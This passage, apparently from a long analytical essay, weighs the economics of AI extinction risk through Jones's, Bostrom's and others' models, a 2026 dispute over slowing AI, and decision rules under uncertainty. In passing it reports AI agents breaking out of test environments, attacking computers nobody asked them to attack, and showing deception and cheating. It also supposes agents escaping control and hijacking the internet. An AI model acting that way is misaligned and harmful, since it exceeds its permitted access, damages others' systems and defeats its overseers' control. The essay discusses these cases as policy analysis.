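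If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. In that case, well-being on Jones's scale is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so it is 6 now and can never exceed 7.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Income multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
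| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side is 5, which is already below 6, so society should stop at once in all three cases.

In a second version of the model, the risk of extinction occurs only once, at the start. If γ is 2 and AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite income would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because it adds at most one point to well-being and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that. But if γ is 1, infinite income justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Unlimited value caused the same problem in Dyson's wager, and Jones finds it unappealing too.

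Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get much lower limits from a similar model. With growth of 30% and γ at 1.5, the highest acceptable immediate extinction risk is only 0.28% (their text says 0.0028%, but their table gives the higher figure). With γ at 2, the limit is about 1 in 87,000. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive, so extra income would add almost nothing to their wellbeing. At that ratio, someone with $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. Jones's limits are more believable because he fits his curve to what people pay for safety.

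Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends Jones's model by letting society pause to work on safety and by including economic growth without the AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk. If waiting makes the AI safer, it may be better to wait, even when taking the risk today would be better than giving up AI for ever.

### What longer lives are worth

The limits change greatly if AI also helps people live longer. Jones supposes it halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

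In this model, extra income can raise well-being only up to a limit, while longer lives can keep adding to it. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the death rate. When the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the combined rate drops from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of well-being worth a third more. That gain alone would justify a risk of 25%. But part of the gain goes to people not yet born, because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so the population grows faster when the death rate falls.

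Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence with risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately then gives them more years than never launching it if

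(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where p is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any p below about 97%.

The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. If people discount future years by 3% a year, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the limit falls from 97% to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future.

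Launching later is usually also an option, so Bostrom calculates how long to wait when safety research keeps lowering the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Under his formula, without discounting, the best wait is about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 19%. Another year of research would then lower it by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of the population would die during that year, most of whom would have survived a launch. If the risk starts at 95%, the best wait is more than 15 years, even though launching immediately would still be better than never launching.

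Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test the finished system, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years. People who are old or ill have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, so no single date is best for everyone. Bostrom opens the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by advising readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and warning that other important factors are missing.

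Future generations are the largest omission. Counting them, as Bostrom did in 2003, would justify far longer delays. Leaving them out means the answer is decided by how long people alive today can expect to live, rather than by the size of the far future.

### From one death to everyone's

All these calculations extrapolate from small risks to much larger ones. A driver who pays $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk would have to pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk at the same rate, and few people have that much. Jones's spending model partly allows for this, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

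Extending this reasoning from one person's death to everyone's is harder to defend. For any individual, a 10% chance of human extinction is as deadly as a disease that kills a tenth of the population. Jones treats the two as equally bad but acknowledges that many people do not. After the disease, nine tenths of humanity would still be alive, and most of the dead would have left family behind. Growiec and Prettner add that survivors can have children, so evolution should have made people more afraid of a shared danger than of one that strikes individuals separately. What people pay to protect themselves from accidents is therefore probably too low a measure of how bad extinction would be. If so, society should spend more on safety than these models recommend, and accept less risk in exchange for AI's benefits.

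*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a different objection, that work like Jones's assumes a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people and leaves out what incentives it would have to harm or help them. Those incentives affect how large the risk is, and a smaller risk would justify less spending.

The inputs also support far fewer than three significant figures. Correcting one unit lowers the baseline from 15.8% of GDP to zero, and changing γ from 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable risk from a third to 4%. Jones told Gilson that he could not say the exact right amount, only that it was far more than anyone now spends. That weaker claim requires assuming much less than his model does. At the same valuation of American lives, raising spending by $1 billion a year for ten years would be worthwhile if the whole $10 billion lowered the risk of extinction by about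 1 in 400,000.

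## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

Slowing AI development would cost far more than a few billion dollars of safety research, so justifying it requires a higher probability of disaster or a larger reduction in that probability. Whether to slow AI development became a public dispute in September 2026, after several people at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, said they thought the technology they were building might kill everyone.

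### Warnings from inside Anthropic

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though not fake, because researchers who see the dangers keep working because they believe a rival would move faster if they stopped.

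Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent AI safe. His colleague Samuel Marks said that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon offered no documents, no examples of leaders ignoring a warning and no proposed law. Others suspected marketing, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But Coxon told Axios that he had left before any of his equity vested, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he was two months short. People rarely give up that much money to promote a former employer, so this is good evidence that he meant what he said.

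It is much weaker evidence that he was right. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and many Anthropic employees would probably have been worried whatever the newest models did, because fear of such a disaster was one of the reasons people founded AI companies. Marks's remark could be explained by senior staff knowing more, or by the people who joined earliest having been the most worried from the start. Outsiders lack evidence that would look different if the danger were small.

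### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive offered some evidence of that kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first is that AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, which has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced incidents of this kind during the summer, in which agents broke out of test environments.

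The incidents did little damage, but Amodei argues that more capable agents with the same faults could do a great deal. He fears that within six to 12 months a group of them could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to having the outside evaluators.

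Amodei saw little point in earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Today's models show deception and cheating, so he thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He does not quantify this claim, which is the most important in the essay.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the proposal. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected it, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but asks why companies should police themselves, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company may well benefit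 from rules that stop every company from advancing. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it has little bearing on whether the agents are dangerous.

### The objection about arithmetic

Homeland Security Newswire replied that talk of extinction distorts the analysis, because almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against human extinction. It wants analysts to assess separately what a system can demonstrably do, how likely harm is, and how bad it would be. It also holds that people with access to the most advanced models have a special duty to supply evidence, since few others can check their claims.

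Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, says more exactly where the evidence is missing. He treats risk as a product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, or roughly how likely a dangerous event is, what it would affect, and how easily that would be destroyed. AI researchers can study the hazard, but in the usual scenarios an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon kills people, and virologists and arms experts are the ones to assess how vulnerable humanity is to those. Benthall adds that if a virus that could kill everyone is feasible at all, people may eventually design it without AI, so society should invest in public health whatever happens to AI.

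He is right that an expert on language models has no special knowledge of epidemics. But bringing a dangerous invention forward by 20 years matters a great deal if defences would have improved during those years. His objection also applies less well to an AI that pursues its own ends by several routes at once. He discusses that case separately and thinks social scientists should study it.

### The break-even probability

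Whether extinction really makes any cost tolerable can be worked out. Let p be the chance of disaster if nobody slows down, L the loss if it happens, r the share of the risk that a slowdown removes, and C the cost of the slowdown. Carrying on has an expected loss of p × L. Slowing down has an expected loss of C + p × (1 − r) × L. Slowing down is therefore better if p × r × L is greater than C, or

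p > C / (L × r)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Costs in the table are in deaths or equally bad losses, and L is the eight billion people now alive. At the American valuation of $10 million a life, the cost in the top row is a trillion dollars.

| Cost of the slowdown | Break-even if it removes 50% of the risk | If it removes 10% | If it removes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 0.0025% | 0.0125% | 0.125% |
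| 1 million deaths | 0.025% | 0.125% | 1.25% |
| 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| 100 million deaths | 2.5% | 12.5% | never worthwhile |

So if only living people count, preventing extinction does not justify every sacrifice. A slowdown that does as much harm as 100 million deaths and removes a tenth of the risk is a mistake unless the chance of disaster is above 12.5%. The objection is much stronger against someone who also counts future generations. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the same slowdown is justified if the chance of disaster is above one in ten million, and hardly anyone in the dispute would put it lower than that.

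Many disagreements about probability don't change whether someone should support a slowdown. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. If a slowdown would cause 10 million deaths but remove half the risk, both should support it, and so should Hubinger. If it would remove a tenth of the risk, the superforecaster should oppose it and the other two should support it. If it would remove a hundredth, the superforecaster and the AI expert should both oppose it, and Hubinger's "more than 10%" may not be high enough to justify it either. Lowering the share of risk removed from 50% to 1% raises the break-even probability fifty-fold, which is more than the difference between any two of these estimates.

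Yet the public argument was mostly about p. As the blogger thezvi argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, sincere disagreements over slowing down usually come from different expectations about how fast AI will improve. Those expectations affect r as well as p, since someone who expects slow progress thinks safety research will keep up anyway and sees little use in an extra year.

If careful companies slow down and careless ones overtake them, the risk rises and the share removed is negative. A higher p then makes the slowdown worse. This is why Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while the others slow down.

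The formula also gives the strength of evidence a sceptic should ask for. Someone who starts at 0.1% and faces a break-even probability of 1.25% needs evidence about 13 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. That standard is demanding for a resignation letter, but not extraordinary. Raising the probability to 50% would take a ratio of 999, but preventing a disaster can be worthwhile even if it probably won't happen.

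The calculation is very different for the hijacked internet. Suppose the damage would be $500 billion and a slowdown would halve its probability. A $50 billion slowdown would then break even if the initial probability were 20%, and one that cost more than $250 billion would never be worthwhile. Amodei's nearest and best-supported danger therefore cannot justify an expensive slowdown unless it is also evidence about a worse danger.

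### Four options

A government has more options than slowing down or carrying on. In the next table, resilience means better defences against attacks and epidemics, with no limits on AI companies. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so delay would mean more deaths from disease. The table puts these at 10 million a year, but that figure and the shares of risk removed are invented. The last three columns give the expected deaths, in millions, for three values of p.

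| Option | Certain cost | Share of risk removed | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | none | none | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| Resilience | 0.1 million | 2% | 7.9 | 78.5 | 784 |
| Slow down by a year | 10 million | 20% | 16.4 | 74 | 650 |
| Stop for ten years | 100 million | 60% | 103 | 132 | 420 |

Resilience is better than carrying on if p is above about 0.06%. A one-year slowdown is better than resilience above about 0.7%, and stopping is better than the slowdown above 2.8%. On these numbers, the superforecaster should choose resilience, while the AI expert and Hubinger should choose to stop, though the AI expert's estimate is only just above the threshold. Stopping is better than carrying on above 2.1%, so an advocate of stopping who compares only those two options will wrongly recommend it when p is between 2.1% and 2.8%, where the slowdown is better.

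Anyone who accepts a single value of p can read the answer from the table. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, so an assessment must consider both but need not multiply them. People who think nobody can justify a single value for p have proposed several other ways to decide.

### Choosing by the worst case

Under the maximin rule, a government picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the table, the rule selects carrying on, although people often assume that it favours caution. None of the four options fully removes the risk that everyone dies, so their worst outcomes differ only in what people gave up beforehand, and if the government carries on, they give up nothing.

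If stopping AI development removed all the risk, maximin would instead favor stopping, even if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion and stopping caused a billion deaths. The rule's result therefore depends heavily on whether a precaution is perfect, which no precaution is, and not at all on how likely the disaster is.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers maximin a bad rule for most regulation, because it would usually leave people worse off. He thinks it may make sense when officials cannot assign probabilities and the worst case is catastrophic. Even then, he warns, the rule is harder to justify if removing the danger is very expensive or means giving up very large gains. AI plausibly meets his conditions for using the rule, but his warning also applies, since the same technology might cure most diseases.

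The strictest form of the precautionary principle has a similar fault. It forbids any activity that might be dangerous until someone proves it safe. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) object that this ignores the harm a ban can do. They also answer the argument that extinction is an infinite loss and so outweighs any finite benefit. A powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone, so forgoing AI may also risk an infinite loss. They note that the EU's version of the principle weighs the consequences of regulating against those of failing to regulate, which brings it close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

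### Using a range of probabilities

Someone who cannot choose between 0.1% and 10% can keep the whole range and reject any option that is worse than some other option throughout it. This rules out carrying on, because resilience is better at any probability above 1 in 1,600. It doesn't rule out any of the other three options, because each is best somewhere in the range. The result is still useful, because people whose risk estimates differ by a factor of 100 can agree to strengthen defences.

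A cautious government could judge each option by its highest expected loss across the range of probabilities. Here, that means acting as if the probability were 10% and stopping AI development for ten years. This rule is less extreme than maximin because it still multiplies each loss by its probability, so it would not justify unlimited sacrifices to avoid a remote danger. But if the range ended at 2% instead of 10%, the same government would slow development for a year.

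Better evidence might narrow the range. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out that AI is harder to assess than what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but not their probabilities, because nobody can complete the list for AI. They propose that one team write detailed stories of possible disasters and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

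The method could lower fears as well as raise them, because a vague dread may shrink when someone has to spell out each step. It would probably work best for disasters like the hijacked internet, where insurers know what damage to businesses costs, and less well for extinction, where they would have no claims to learn from.

### A lower bar for larger dangers

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price, building on earlier work with Matthew Connolly, proposes as a rule of thumb that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before people may safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they treat many cases of chest pain as possible heart attacks. Criminal courts require strong proof of guilt because they most want to avoid convicting an innocent person. Price concludes that the burden of proof lies on people who want to set the danger from AI aside, while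 Homeland Security Newswire places it on the other side. He also cautions against dismissing a warning because of the speaker's motives, unless those motives affect the warning's credibility.

Price suggests the rate of serious airline accidents, about one in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. At that probability, AI would cause 800 expected deaths. Preventing them would be worth $8 billion at $10 million a life, enough to pay for a thorough investigation. But the resilience programme in the table would prevent only 16 of those deaths, at a cost equivalent to 100,000 deaths. Such a low threshold is therefore useful for deciding whether to investigate a danger, but a poor guide to whether to slow down a whole industry. The 1942 physicists used it to justify investigation when they calculated whether a bomb could ignite the air.

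Price recognizes that a Pascal's mugger could exploit the rule by describing a large enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. They are, but a particular policy may still have little effect on that risk.

### Policies that do well in many futures

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to stop arguing about exact probabilities and look for policies that work reasonably well whether very capable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Their examples are technical expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums where countries can talk. They accept that being unprepared could be disastrous, but think people underrate the harm from premature rules, such as research that nobody starts. That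 harm is hard to see, and people can defend almost any further precaution by appealing to catastrophe.

There is more than one sensible way to measure whether an option does "reasonably well" across scenarios. One measure is how many more deaths an option causes than the best option at the same probability. Between 0.1% and 10%, stopping does best on this measure, because it is never worse than the best option by more than about 95 million deaths, while slowing down can be worse by 230 million and resilience by 364 million. Another measure is how many times as many deaths an option causes as the best one. Resilience does best on this measure, because it is at most slightly less than twice as bad as the best option, while slowing down can be about twice as bad and stopping 13 times as bad. The two measures therefore pick options at opposite ends of the debate. The approach works best for policies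 with so little downside that the choice of measure makes no difference, which is true of most of the RAND examples.

### Testing before deciding

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to spend almost without limit on keeping their options open, by hiring experts, securing access to information and preparing legal powers. This preparation is worthwhile only if a government might learn something that changes its decision.

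Suppose the chance of disaster is either 10% or 0.1%, and your credence in the higher figure is one in ten. The average chance is then 1.09%, and the best immediate choice from the table is to slow down for a year. Now suppose that researchers could run a test that gives a warning nine times in ten if the higher figure is right and one time in ten if the lower one is. The possibilities, with expected losses in deaths, are:

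- **Slow down now, without a test:** 80 million.
- **Test first, and build resilience meanwhile:** 61 million on average.
  - The test gives a warning (18% of the time). Your credence in the higher figure rises to one half, and you stop for ten years: 262 million.
  - The test gives no warning (82%). Your credence falls to about 1%, and resilience is enough: 17 million.
- **Slow down while testing:** 67 million on average.
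  - The test gives a warning (18%), and you extend the slowdown to ten years: 262 million.
  - The test gives no warning (82%), and you resume after a year: 24 million.

Without the test, you would slow down for a year in both worlds, which is too short in the dangerous world and a waste in the other. What the test reveals is worth up to 18 million lives, far more than any test would cost.

The result for testing first assumes that stopping is still possible when the answer arrives. If it is not, only resilience is left, and the expected loss is 86 million. Slowing down while testing adds to the loss, but we assume it keeps the option of stopping open. It is the better plan if the chance of being too late is above about 23%. This is the strongest version of Amodei's argument for an extra year, since what researchers learn in that year is part of what justifies the delay. The dispute then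 becomes about how soon AI is likely to pass the point at which anyone could still stop it, which people can discuss with some evidence.

### Resilience or restriction

In a piece written for the Knight First Amendment Institute before the autumn dispute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should invest in resilience before they restrict AI companies. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. In their view, a measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

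They also doubt that restrictions would last. Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they worked as well as they did because enriched uranium is hard to make. AI has no equivalent material, and rivals catch up within months. Keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation would therefore require licences for new models, limits on downloadable models, and stricter rules as the technology spread. If the whole defence relied on such controls, a single discovery that made training cheaper could make it fail.

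Their best example is computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and the lasting solution was to find and fix flaws faster, by paying people who reported them and using automated tools that were available to defenders as well as attackers. For biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. They admit that the change will not be smooth, that hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that governments have neglected this work because it needs many agencies to cooperate.

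The strength of this case depends on how much of the risk resilience can remove. If it removed 15% instead of the 2% in the table, slowing down would become the better choice only if the probability of disaster were above about 2.5%, instead of 0.7%. But Kapoor and Narayanan are writing about misuse by people, and their evidence comes from harms that society survived and learned from. Nobody can recover from extinction, so resilience can help only by preventing it.

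Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that AI will change the world slowly also helps less here than it does with jobs. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan expects the large effects to take decades because businesses and institutions adapt slowly. But he and Kapoor acknowledge in their essay that an attacker does not have to wait for institutions to adapt, and neither would an AI agent that had escaped control.

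The two policies also conflict less than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A short slowdown would do the same on a larger scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable, and proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators and limits on how far AI may improve itself unchecked. Those laws would be precautionary and burden the companies, but a legislature would have to pass them, so they have at most two of the three marks of an extraordinary measure.

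### When proof comes too late

Waiting for demonstrated harm is also risky. Winter and Bullock, who oppose early restrictions, warn that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. A government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably miss the period in which a measured response could work. Sarma and colleagues argue that policies for jobs can wait for visible effects on employment, but policies for dangerous abilities should take effect when a model first shows such an ability, before companies release it.

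They suggest deciding in advance which observations would call for a reassessment, such as AI systems finishing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Amodei's claim that AI is now the main cause of faster AI progress concerns the same kind of evidence. But they advise against an automatic response, because thresholds are hard to define and AI has already passed several that once seemed remarkable, with little change in policy.

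That history matters for the decision tree. If a government would demand near-certainty before stopping, it would build resilience whatever the test showed, because a warning would raise its credence in the higher figure only to one half. Its expected loss would then be 86 million deaths instead of 61 million, and the money spent on the test would be wasted.
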